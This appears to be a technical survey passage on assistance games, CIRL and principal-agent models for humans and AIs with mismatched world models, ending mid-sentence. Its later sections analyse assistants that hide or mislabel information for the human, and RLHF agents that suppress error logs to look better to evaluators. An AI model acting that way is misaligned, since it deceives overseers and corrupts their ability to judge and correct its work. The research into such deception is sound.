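# Assistance games and principal-agent models when the human and the AI have different world models

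## Assistance games and the assumption of a shared world

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a human and an AI system work towards the same goal, but only the human knows the goal at the start. Both receive the same reward, so the AI does well only if it learns what the human wants and helps achieve it. Researchers use the model to study value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its users want when people often state their objectives wrongly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, which earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In the paper's proposed model, the AI starts out uncertain about the reward and learns about it from what the human does. The paper calls this model cooperative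 inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a name that later writers use more or less interchangeably with "assistance game".

Economists have a related family of models, in which a principal (such as an employer) delegates a task to an agent (such as an employee) and has to design incentives because the agent has desires of her own. In an assistance game, the human is the principal and the AI is the agent, but the AI has no separate desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute misalignment in AI entirely to what the principal knows and the agent does not.

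That diagnosis omits cases where the human or the AI is wrong about what a button does, or where the two describe the world in terms that do not match. The standard definitions exclude these cases, mostly implicitly.

### The parts of the model

Assistance games build on the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model of choices made in sequence. A *state* describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to determine how good it is and what can happen next. An *action* is something a party can do in a state. The *dynamics*, or transition function, written T(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The *reward* is a number that measures how good it is to take a given action in a given state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *value* is the expected total reward from following it, with later rewards counting for less. This expectation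 depends on the dynamics, so two people who assume different dynamics can assign different values to the same policy even if they agree about every reward.

A CIRL game adds a second player and a hidden goal. Its definition is a tuple:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot ("robot" is the literature's term for any AI assistant). T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) gives the dynamics, which now depend on both players' actions. Θ is the set of goals the human might have, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward that both players receive if her goal is θ. P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability of each combination of starting state and goal. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts.

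The game begins with a starting state and a goal drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees the goal. At each step, the human and the robot see the current state, act, and see each other's action, and then the state changes according to T. The robot's policy may depend on the whole history of states and actions, but not on the rewards, because they would reveal the goal.

In a small example from the 2016 paper, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, and the 92 staples are worth 46.9. If she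 makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is worth 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn to give the robot better information about θ. In the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

The human's signal works only because both players know what the robot's machine can do. Suppose the human wrongly believed that a mixed run would yield 40 of each. She would then expect a value of 41 from making one of each and at least 46 from making two of the kind she prefers, so she would never send the signal. The robot, expecting her to use it, would infer from two staples that θ was below 41/92. At θ = 0.49, the pair would end up with 46.9 instead of 51. The loss is modest here, but it arises from the players' different beliefs about the machine, not from a wrong goal or carelessness.

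The human and the AI share three parts of the tuple. There is one S, so both sort situations into the same states. There is one T, so both expect the same results from the same actions. There is also one P₀, and in the paper's words, "both actors know a prior distribution over possible reward functions." The tuple describes only the game, not the players' beliefs about it, but game theory usually assumes that players know the game they are playing. Under that assumption, the model can't represent a human who is wrong about T.

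### Why the reduction to one planner needs one world

Cooperative games with hidden information are very hard to solve in general, since each player has to keep track of what the other might know. CIRL avoids the worst of this difficulty because, by its central theorem, it reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker that cannot see the whole state. The decision-maker acts on a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden possibilities that it updates by Bayes' rule after each observation.

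The argument comes from control theory. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, consider several controllers who steer one system, each with some private observations. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what every controller sees. Because the right action for a controller may depend on its private observations, the coordinator gives it a *prescription*, a rule that says what to do for each thing the controller might privately observe.

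The simplest case that Nayyar and colleagues consider has two controllers with two actions each, one bit that both see, and one further bit private to each. A controller's full strategy names an action for each of four combinations of bits, so there are 16 strategies per controller and 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator can instead treat the two values of the common bit separately. Each value leaves 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions, or 32 in total. This works because the expected cost splits into one term for each value of the common bit. Both terms use the same joint distribution, which they take as given.

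In a CIRL game, the only private information is θ, the human's goal. The game is equivalent to a POMDP in which a coordinator observes the states and actions, gives the robot an action, and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible goal. The hidden state is the pair of world state and goal, so the POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's choice depends only on the current state and its belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, proves the equivalence by simulation. Each player can privately run the coordinator's computation and follow its own instruction, so nobody has to build a coordinator.

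The coordinator is supposed to maximise an expectation, which requires a single set of probabilities. If the human and the robot have different transition functions, every joint plan has two expected values, and "the best joint plan" is no longer well defined. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies this case, in which two agents have the same reward function and disagree only about transition probabilities. It proves that any two-player stochastic game, including one with plain conflicts of interest, can be rewritten in this form. For example, if one party is sure that a lever leads to a state worth 1, and the other is sure that it leads to a state worth 0, they will fight over the lever as two people with opposed desires would. Disagreement about dynamics can thus bring back all the conflict that the common reward was meant to remove. Dimitrakakis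 and colleagues note that the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP only when the two models coincide.

The simulation step also fails. Each player would run the coordinator's computation on a different model, so they could arrive at different prescriptions, and the robot would then interpret the human's actions using a prescription she was not following. T does not depend on θ, so the robot can learn about the goal only from the human's choice of action, not from the change of state itself. What it can infer from her choice depends on what she expected the action to do, so a difference in T can mislead it. A difference in P₀ causes a similar problem, because the human uses the prior to work out what the robot currently believes about her.

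Faster algorithms also rely on the shared dynamics. Hadfield-Menell describes one that uses the fact that the human has full information. For each goal and robot plan, it computes her best reply directly instead of listing every rule she might follow. In a cooking game with three possible recipes, this cut the solving time from about 395 seconds to 0.11. But the algorithm computes the best reply under T, whether or not she would agree that it is best.

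Even with a shared world, the reduction yields the best policies only for two players who could be programmed together in advance, an arrangement that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves call "clearly infeasible in reality". *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) explains that without this coordination, the robot needs a belief about the human's goal, the human needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about that, and so on without end. The paper's solution replaces the perfectly rational human with a noisy one but keeps the single T and the single P₀.

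### Reading a goal from behaviour

The robot's half of the problem is older than CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from behaviour, given some assumption about how the one produces the other. In its first form the assumption was that the person acts optimally. That is too strict, since one slip would rule out her true goal, and it also leaves many reward functions that fit equally well. Most later work assumes instead that she is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that she chooses better actions more often, in proportion to the exponential of their value:

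π(a | s; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting well from then on, if the goal is θ. The parameter β is an inverse temperature, though it is also called the temperature parameter or the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she chooses the best action more reliably. To update a prior over goals, an observer multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the probability of the observed action under that θ, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

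Q is where the world model hides. Written out for a person acting alone,

Q(s, a; θ) = R(s, a; θ) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′; θ),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and V is the value of continuing from there. The formula is supposed to predict what a person will choose, so the T inside it ought to be the dynamics she plans with, her *internal model*. In practice it is nearly always the real T, or the robot's best estimate of it. Hadfield-Menell sets out the Bayesian version of IRL with one environment, which serves both as the physics of the task and as the basis of the demonstrator's choices. He also remarks that enough data will reveal the environment, whereas no amount will reveal the goal without assumptions that link goals to behaviour. Shared dynamics are part of that link. A robot could learn exactly how the world works and still misread a person who does not know.

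The parameter β allows only for random mistakes. The Boltzmann formula treats errors as independent, and makes an error less likely the more reward the person would lose by it. But someone with a wrong model of the world makes the same error every time, and may make it most reliably when the stakes are highest.

The choice of human model matters a good deal even when the human and the robot share a world model. Fisac and colleagues simulated a kitchen with four possible recipes and a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 5. When the human used her actions as hints and the robot read them that way, they finished the right dish 97 per cent of the time. When the human acted as if the robot already knew the recipe, and the robot used standard IRL, the rate was 46 per cent. The first robot succeeded because it treated each action as a hint, but this also makes it more dependent on knowing what the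 human thought she was doing.

### The assumption in current work

The most recent papers have made assistance games faster to solve and much larger, but they still assume a shared world. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses nearly the same tuple as the 2016 paper, with one transition measure, and states that both players know P₀. Its example is a block-building task in which two blocks are already stacked and the human and the robot will each add one more. The human wants one of two shapes. The first needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Placing a block at the side is sensible for either shape, so a robot using ordinary IRL learns little from seeing her do it. If the robot's prior probability for the first shape is b, this observation can raise it to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot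 assumes she is. If b is below one third, the updated probability stays below one half, so the robot builds the second shape whatever she does.

Their alternative robot asks what a human would do if she expected the robot to be learning from her. Someone who wanted the second shape could have signalled it by building upwards without losing any reward, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants the first. In the limit of a perfectly rational human, the robot becomes certain after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this solves the whole game optimally whenever every goal has its own signals that the human can send without losing reward. The proof compares the value of actions to the human with their value to the team, and it calculates both with the same transition function T.

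Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, assume less of a shared world. Their human and assistant meet over many rounds, and only the human sees the preference for each round. The paper assumes no prior over preferences, which can follow any sequence as long as nobody adjusts it in response to play. No state carries over between rounds, so the players have no dynamics to disagree about. The paper gives efficient learning algorithms for both players whose total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also shows that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction. The reward function is the only part of the shared world that remains. It maps a pair of actions and a preference directly to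 a payoff, so it already accounts for the consequences of the actions, and the human's algorithm plans with the correct function.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft. Their game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and it too has one state space, one transition distribution and one predefined distribution over goals.

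### Four ways to differ

"Different world models" covers several situations that need different treatment. In a hypothetical room with two switches, the left one leads to a safe state and the right one to an unsafe state.

The human and the AI may have *observed* different things. Suppose a wiring diagram is behind a panel and only the AI has seen it. Before the AI looked, both gave the same odds to each possible wiring, and they agree on how to interpret the diagram. The difference disappears once the AI shows the human the diagram. The controllers in Nayyar and colleagues' model differ only in this way.

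The human and the AI may differ about the *dynamics*. For example, the human is convinced that the right-hand switch is the safe one and plans accordingly. Dimitrakakis and colleagues model this disagreement with two transition functions over one set of states.

The human and the AI may have different *priors*. Both think the room could be wired either way, and both have seen the same evidence, but one started out 90 per cent confident that the left switch was safe and the other only 20 per cent. Much of economics and game theory rules this out by assuming a common prior, so that people's beliefs can differ only because they have seen different evidence.

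The human and the AI may also have different *state spaces*. The human might sort outcomes by whether a lamp comes on, and have no category that matches the AI's distinction between safe and unsafe. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) has a notation that can represent this. It models one agent acting for several principals and gives each principal j a separate POMDP, Dʲ = (Sʲ, A, Tʲ, Uʲ, O, Ωʲ, n), with that person's own states, transition beliefs, utility function and beliefs about how observations arise. Only the agent's possible actions A, its possible observations O and the number of steps n are the same for every principal.

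How a disagreement is classified depends on how the model is set up. If the model treats the wiring as a hidden part of the state, the human and the AI can agree on what each switch does under each wiring, and their disagreement about dynamics becomes a disagreement about priors. If we also assume that the human started from the common prior and then saw something misleading, it becomes a difference in observations, which games with private observations can already handle. That assumption may not hold for a real person. A difference in state space can't be converted this way, because the human and the AI have no agreed set of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

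### Two switches

In a numerical version of the second case, the human values the safe state at 1 and the unsafe state at 0, but she has the two switches reversed in her mind. She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, and she can't learn from the result of her press because she doesn't see it. She presses the right-hand switch, which leads to the unsafe state, with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88.

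The AI knows the real wiring and assumes that she knows it too. It initially assigns each goal a probability of 0.5. It expects her to press the right switch with probability 0.88 if she wants the unsafe state and 0.12 if she wants the safe one. After one press of the right switch, it therefore assigns a probability of 0.88 to her wanting the unsafe state. After three presses, the odds are e⁶ to 1, or about 400 to 1, and the probability is 0.998.

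Her slips are too rare to correct the AI's inference. Each press of the right-hand switch adds 2 to the log odds of the wrong goal and each press of the left-hand switch subtracts 2, so with her slips included, the average press adds about 1.5. After ten presses, the odds in favour of the wrong goal are typically in the millions. If the AI then takes over the switches, it delivers the unsafe state and she gets 0, whereas an AI that ignored her and tossed a coin would have got her 0.5 on average.

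An AI that knew she had mixed up the switches would draw the opposite conclusion from the same presses, with the same confidence. The presses alone don't favour either conclusion. Whether richer behaviour could reveal both her belief and her goal is a separate question.

The problem gets worse if the AI assumes the human is more rational. With β = 5, one press raises the AI's credence to 0.993, and in the limit that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use, one press makes it certain. They argue that a robot which reads actions as signals gives people more control over the outcome, even when its model of them is inaccurate. In this room the human would have control, but it would work in reverse, because the harder she tried to steer towards safety, the more surely the robot would take her the other way.

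Feedback about outcomes would help. The assistant that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe sees the reward at the end of each round, whereas the robot in a CIRL game sees only states and actions. If that assistant were in this room and chose the final state after watching her press a switch, it would find that the unsafe state gives no reward after she presses the right switch. It could then learn to answer that press with the safe state, without working out why she presses it. Their performance guarantee would not carry over, though, because it covers a human who plans with the correct reward function, and this human has the switches the wrong way round.

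## Treating disagreement as missing information

The most conservative way to model a disagreement between a human and an AI leaves the standard assistance game almost unchanged. The human and the AI share one set of states, one transition function and one prior, but they observe different things. On this view, a person who presses the wrong switch either has not seen the wiring diagram or has seen an inaccurate copy.

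The idea has a long history in economics. Aumann (1976) reports in *Agreeing to Disagree* that John Harsanyi defended the common prior by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz note that the usual justification for the common prior is learning, because experience and conversation give everyone access to informative events.

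The assumption also keeps "the best joint plan" well defined, and it gives the parties a way to resolve every disagreement, because the one with the evidence can show it to the other.

### Assistance games with private observations

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, work out what this view implies. A partially observable assistance game (POAG) is a tuple

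M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴬ}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ωᴴ, Ωᴬ}, O, P₀, γ⟩

in which the superscript A stands for the assistant. Ωᴴ and Ωᴬ are the sets of things that the human and the assistant can observe. O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ) is the probability that they observe oᴴ and oᴬ after their actions have led to state s′. The rest is as in CIRL, except that neither party necessarily sees the state, and each has to act on its own history of observations and actions. Because O depends on both actions, the assistant can affect what the human sees.

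Games in which both the human and the AI have private observations are much harder to solve than CIRL games, where the human's goal is the only private information. Finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general, so exact solutions are feasible only for small games. If the two parties share everything they observe, the game again becomes an ordinary POMDP, which is probably easier to solve.

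Emmons and colleagues show that a human in a POAG can form *calibrated* beliefs if she knows the game M and the assistant's policy, even if she knows little else. Calibrated means that 70 per cent of the things she gives a probability of 0.7 are true. The proof treats the assistant as part of her environment and applies Bayes' rule. The result still holds when the assistant hides things from her, because hiding things makes her less certain without biasing her beliefs. Emmons and colleagues therefore call this "interference" rather than "deception".

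### When an optimal assistant hides things

One observation is *more informative* than another if you could simulate the second from the first without knowing the state, by blurring or discarding part of the first, but not the reverse. The assistant's action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but given the human a more informative observation, whatever action she took.

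An assistant has no private information if the human's observations always determine its own. In that case, some optimal pair of policies involves no actions that interfere with the human's observations, and she can take what she sees at face value. In one example, the assistant installs CUDA, a software package for graphics chips, on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, she expects −0.5 from the experiment and skips it. If the assistant first turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success, and the average payoff is 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its own errors.

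The result changes once the assistant knows something that the human does not. Suppose the human wants to install CUDA and sees a list of up to ten available versions. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can delete entries from the list. If the list has five versions and two are compatible, she picks a working one from the full list with probability 0.4. If the assistant deletes the three incompatible ones, she always succeeds. The assistant can edit the list in 2¹⁰ ways. Only deleting nothing avoids interference, and it gives her no information about compatibility. Every optimal pair of policies therefore includes interference, even though the two have the same goal and the human plays perfectly.

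This seems to contradict a classic theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off because she can ignore it. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by defining interference for whole policies as well as for single actions. A deletion viewed alone removes information, but if the human knows that the assistant deletes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which she could not have worked out from the full list. They prove that every POAG has an optimal pair of policies with no interference at the policy level. Roughly, if the assistant had a more informative policy with the same effects, it could switch to that policy, and the human could ignore the extra information and act as before.

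If the assistant can send the human messages, it also no longer needs to interfere, because it can leave the list alone and tell her which versions work. The theorem assumes that sending messages carries no penalty and that she understands them. Emmons and colleagues doubt that either assumption always holds in practice, so they expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text.

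### Short-sighted and noisy humans

These results assume a human who plays her part in an optimal plan. A short-sighted human, who takes the best immediate reward whenever her choice has no effect on the state, gives the assistant a different reason to interfere. In the paper's example, she chooses between two nodes of a computing cluster, and later the assistant chooses a node for her. Getting her preferred brand of processor is worth 1 in her own choice, and getting her preferred type of node, built for either graphics chips or ordinary processors, is worth 10 in the later choice. When both nodes on offer have ordinary processors, her choice reveals only her favourite brand, but the assistant can learn which type she prefers by making one of them look like a graphics node. With even odds on each preference, the false label lowers her expected reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 5 later.

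Here a channel from the assistant to the human does not help, because the human has the information that the assistant lacks. An optimal human could signal her preferences with a code, such as choosing the first node if she prefers graphics chips, but Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. With channels in both directions, at least one optimal pair of policies has a short-sighted human and no interference of either kind.

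An AI can have an incentive to interfere when the human is Boltzmann-rational, even if neither party has private information. Suppose she must choose between two options for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A manual page shows which option is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. With the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0 and, at β = 1, chooses the worse option about 2 per cent of the time. With the manual, she hardly ever errs when the better option is worth 7, but she errs 27 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. Her expected reward is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. A message channel can't help because neither party has anything to tell the other.

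This last result depends heavily on the Boltzmann formula. The authors describe the manual as longer and easier to misread, but the model includes neither length nor difficulty. The human errs more only because she learns that less is at stake. The result is at least as much a reason to be careful with the formula as a reason to expect helpful assistants to withhold manuals.

Emmons and colleagues studied the trade-offs by simulating a choice among five products. Each product is worth the sum of two numbers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product. The assistant sees the second number for some products and can hide products from her. She then makes a Boltzmann choice based on the numbers she can still see. The assistant hides the products whose second numbers it expects to be lowest. They ran 30,000 trials per setting, varying the number of hidden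 products from 0 to 4, the human's rationality parameter β from 0.01 to 100, and the number of private observations from 0 to 5. When the human chose almost at random and the assistant had two private observations, it did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. As she became more rational, hiding products wasted more of her own information. An assistant with no private observations lost reward with each product it hid, and the gain from hiding grew with the number of private observations.

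The extreme cases, in which she chooses at random or always takes the highest number she sees, have exact solutions:

| Second numbers the assistant sees | Human's choice | None hidden | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | random | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 2 | highest visible | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| 0 | highest visible | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
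| 5 | highest visible | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

A human who could see both numbers for every product would earn about 1.48 on average. Even an assistant that knows all five of its numbers therefore recovers only a little over half of the possible gain by hiding products. Telling her the numbers would recover all of it.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the behaviour

The assistant in a POAG hides things for the human's benefit. The outlook is worse when developers train an AI on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of AI behaviours, and the developers fit a reward function to these choices and train the AI to maximise it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when the evaluator sees only part of each behaviour. Their evaluator prefers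 observations o to observations o′ with probability

P(o ≻ o′) = σ(β(E_B[G | o] − E_B[G | o′])),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), G is the total reward of a whole sequence of states, and E_B[G | o] is the total she expects, given her belief B about what lies behind o. The standard algorithm assumes that she saw everything. It therefore learns how good each sequence looks to her, and the AI learns to look good.

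Lang and colleagues name two ways this goes wrong, both relative to the policy that is really best. In *deceptive inflation*, the AI looks better and the evaluator overestimates it more. In *overjustification*, the AI gives up real reward so that she underestimates it less. They prove that when each state always produces the same observation, an AI that looks optimal but isn't must do at least one of these. Apparent reward equals true reward plus overestimation minus underestimation, so a policy that looks better than the best one while being worse must have raised overestimation or lowered underestimation.

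In their main example, an AI installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and then tries to install CUDA, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The AI can suppress error messages, and the evaluator would deduct a further r for a failure hidden this way. If the log does not mention CUDA, she thinks with probability p that it hides a failure, and otherwise that the AI did not try. She values a visible failure at −4 and a silent log at 1 − p(5 + r) on average, so she prefers the silent log whenever p < 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the threshold is about 0.83, so an evaluator who is 80 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure would still reward the AI for hiding it. Suspicion can also cause problems. In another example, the evaluator doubts that a quiet installation happened at all, so the AI learns to produce long logs that she would rather not read.

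Giving the learning algorithm a correct model of what the evaluator sees and believes helps, but it is not always enough. Some changes to the reward function average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs after every possible observation, so they don't affect her choices, and even unlimited comparisons can't reveal them. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so her choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of installation. The algorithm could wrongly infer that she highly values installations with suppressed errors. In four small tests, the standard algorithm never found the optimal policy. An algorithm with the correct model of the evaluator found it in three, though the authors put one of these successes down to luck.

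These failures require more than partial observation. Lang and colleagues note that if the evaluator knew the AI's policy and reasoned perfectly about the true dynamics, apparent and true reward would be equal on average for every policy. If the AI always tried to install CUDA and always suppressed errors, she would take silence to mean failure, and the AI would gain nothing by suppressing errors. But in the example, p stays fixed while training changes the AI, so she is no longer the calibrated human of a POAG. B can be any distribution over the sequences, including one based on a false picture of how the world works, so the analysis covers more than missing information.

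Some later work concerns what each party can see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) includes cases in which giving the human more information, or the AI less, makes the AI defer less. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) notes that a reward model that considers only the current observation can have the wrong form when part of the state is hidden. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents against a monitor that sees the whole interaction and learns to expose deception. This training reduced deception more than earlier methods did.

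Other papers study mistaken beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that priming people to hold different beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their stated preferences. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes evaluators who cannot see what the AI did from those who mispredict its later consequences, and addresses the second group. More complete logs would not help evaluators who already see everything the AI did but mispredict the result.

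### How little disagreement a common prior allows

Something is *common knowledge* between two parties if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if their evidence is entirely different.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the human gives an event probability q₁ and the AI gives it q₂. Each party's information divides the possible states into cells, which are sets of states that the party cannot tell apart. Common knowledge means that the real state lies in a set P that is made up of whole cells for each party, and that in every state in P the human's probability is q₁ and the AI's is q₂. If we average over the human's cells in P, weighting them by the shared prior, the probability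 of the event given P is q₁. If we do the same with the AI's cells, it is q₂. Both averages are the same quantity, so q₁ = q₂.

Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. One person tosses it once and gets heads, and the other tosses it once and gets tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, they may need more than one exchange to agree, but they can't settle on different numbers. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that such exchanges always end in agreement when each party's information partition has finitely many cells, although in some constructed cases the two repeat the same conflicting numbers for many rounds first.

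Agreement can also be quick. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, cites Scott Aaronson's result that two parties with a common prior can agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of how many states there are.

In the room with two switches, then, a human and an AI who trust each other and keep stating their probabilities must eventually agree about which switch is safe. Aumann observed that real people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily", and thought this might count against Harsanyi's position. He did not think it was conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning. Different priors or biased updating could explain such disagreement, but the model allows neither. Under a common prior, a human who reasons correctly can be uninformed, or unlucky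 in what she has seen, but she cannot hold a systematically false account of how the world works, because her confident beliefs have to be true as often as she thinks they are.

Nayebi calls the common prior a very strong assumption for humans and AI systems, and says it is unlikely to hold even between two humans. Without it, the paper's protocol can still bring two parties to agreement, but this takes on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of states. If a state consists of 40 yes-or-no facts, D is about a trillion.

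### Adding the dynamics to the state

Defenders of the common prior can reply that the state space was too small. Aumann already argued that a full description of a state includes how each person comes by her information. By the same reasoning, it can include the wiring w of the switches, as in the conversion described earlier. If Tw is the dynamics under wiring w, both parties accept a single transition function,

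T((s′, w) | (s, w), a) = Tw(s′ | s, a),

and they differ only in their evidence about w.

This changes what the AI infers. Suppose both wirings are equally likely at first. The AI sees the real one, while the human reads a note about it that she knows is wrong one time in ten, so she is 90 per cent confident in it. The rest of the example is as before, with β = 2. If she presses the switch that leads to the unsafe state, the AI's probability that she wants that state rises to 0.77, compared with 0.88 when it assumed she knew the wiring. If she keeps favouring that switch, the odds that she wants the unsafe state level off at about 9 to 1 instead of growing without limit. The AI never rules out that the note was wrong, so it has a reason to show her the diagram before it takes over.

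The reply is a good one when the model correctly describes how people come to be wrong. Here the model must use the figure of one in ten, and the human must accept that figure too. Suppose that half of all people mix up the switches, while each of them is 90 per cent sure of having them right. No common prior fits these people, because they are wrong five times as often as they expect. An AI that relied on the one-in-ten figure would still reach odds of 9 to 1 about what they want, even though their presses are no evidence of it. The usual justification for a common prior is that people learn from experience. These people would correct their beliefs if they saw where each switch led, but in this room they never do.

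## Inferring the mistaken model and serving the goal behind it

A person who has the two switches reversed makes choices that look poor under the real dynamics but are nearly optimal under her internal model. On the second view of different world models, the AI should estimate that internal model, use it to infer her goal, and then pursue that goal under the real dynamics.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this view into an algorithm and tested it on people. They cite everyday errors, such as hitting a tennis ball into the net or skidding on an icy road, and a classic finding that people ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects will fly. Most earlier methods attributed such errors to random noise or a known bias in planning.

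### Learning what the person expects

The algorithm assumes a variant of the Boltzmann formula, in which a person in state s takes action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. The values Q satisfy the *soft Bellman equation*,

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

The expectation is over next states s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a). V is a "soft" maximum, which approaches the value of the best action when that action is much better than the rest. There is no β because the scale of the rewards has the same effect. Reddy and colleagues take R as known on a set of training tasks and solve for T, the person's internal model, whereas standard inverse reinforcement learning solves for R.

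The usual method of fitting a predictor to records of states, actions and next states can't learn this T, because the next state in each record is what happened, not what the person expected. The only evidence of her expectation is the action she chose.

Their method, *inverse soft Q-learning*, recovers the expectation indirectly. It gives each training task i its own value function Qᵢ, but all tasks share one internal model T_φ, where φ stands for the adjustable parameters. It then solves a constrained problem:

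minimise Σᵢ Σ −log πᵢ(a | s), subject to δᵢ(s, a) = 0 for every task, state and action.

The inner sum runs over the person's recorded choices on task i. The soft Bellman error δᵢ is the gap between Qᵢ(s, a) and the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation, computed with the known reward Rᵢ and the internal model T_φ. Many different Qᵢ could predict her choices, but the constraint allows only those that someone with reward Rᵢ and beliefs T_φ could hold, so fitting Qᵢ to her choices also fits T_φ to her beliefs. In practice the algorithm replaces the constraint with a penalty proportional to δᵢ², and in continuous state spaces it computes the penalty only at randomly sampled points.

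In the room with two switches, suppose half of all people have the switches reversed. The AI first asks the person to produce the safe state, so it knows her goal. With β = 2, each press of the right-hand switch multiplies the odds that she has them reversed by e², and three presses raise the probability to 0.998. On the next task, the AI does not know her goal. If she presses the right-hand switch again, the AI now assigns a probability of 0.88 to her wanting the safe state.

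In more complicated settings, the algorithm can more easily infer the wrong internal model, because many models can explain the same choices. With only one training task, it may conclude that the person expects every action to take her straight to the target. Training on several tasks with different targets rules this out, because the same model can't have every action lead straight to each of them.

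Reddy and colleagues also try an *action-intent prior*, which builds the internal model out of pieces of the real one:

T_φ(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a*) f(a* | s, a).

Here T is the real dynamics, the sum runs over actions a*, and f is the probability that someone who takes action a means to do what a* really does. For the person with reversed switches, f(left | right) = 1. The prior leaves much less to learn. In a world of 49 squares and four moves, a full table of beliefs has 49 × 4 × 49 = 9,604 entries, while f has 49 × 4 × 4 = 784. But under this prior, the person can expect only outcomes that some real action would produce.

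### From the expected outcome to the real action

Once the AI has the internal model, it can help with a new task without knowing the reward. It watches the person's input aᴴ, works out which next state she expects, and takes the real action whose outcome comes closest:

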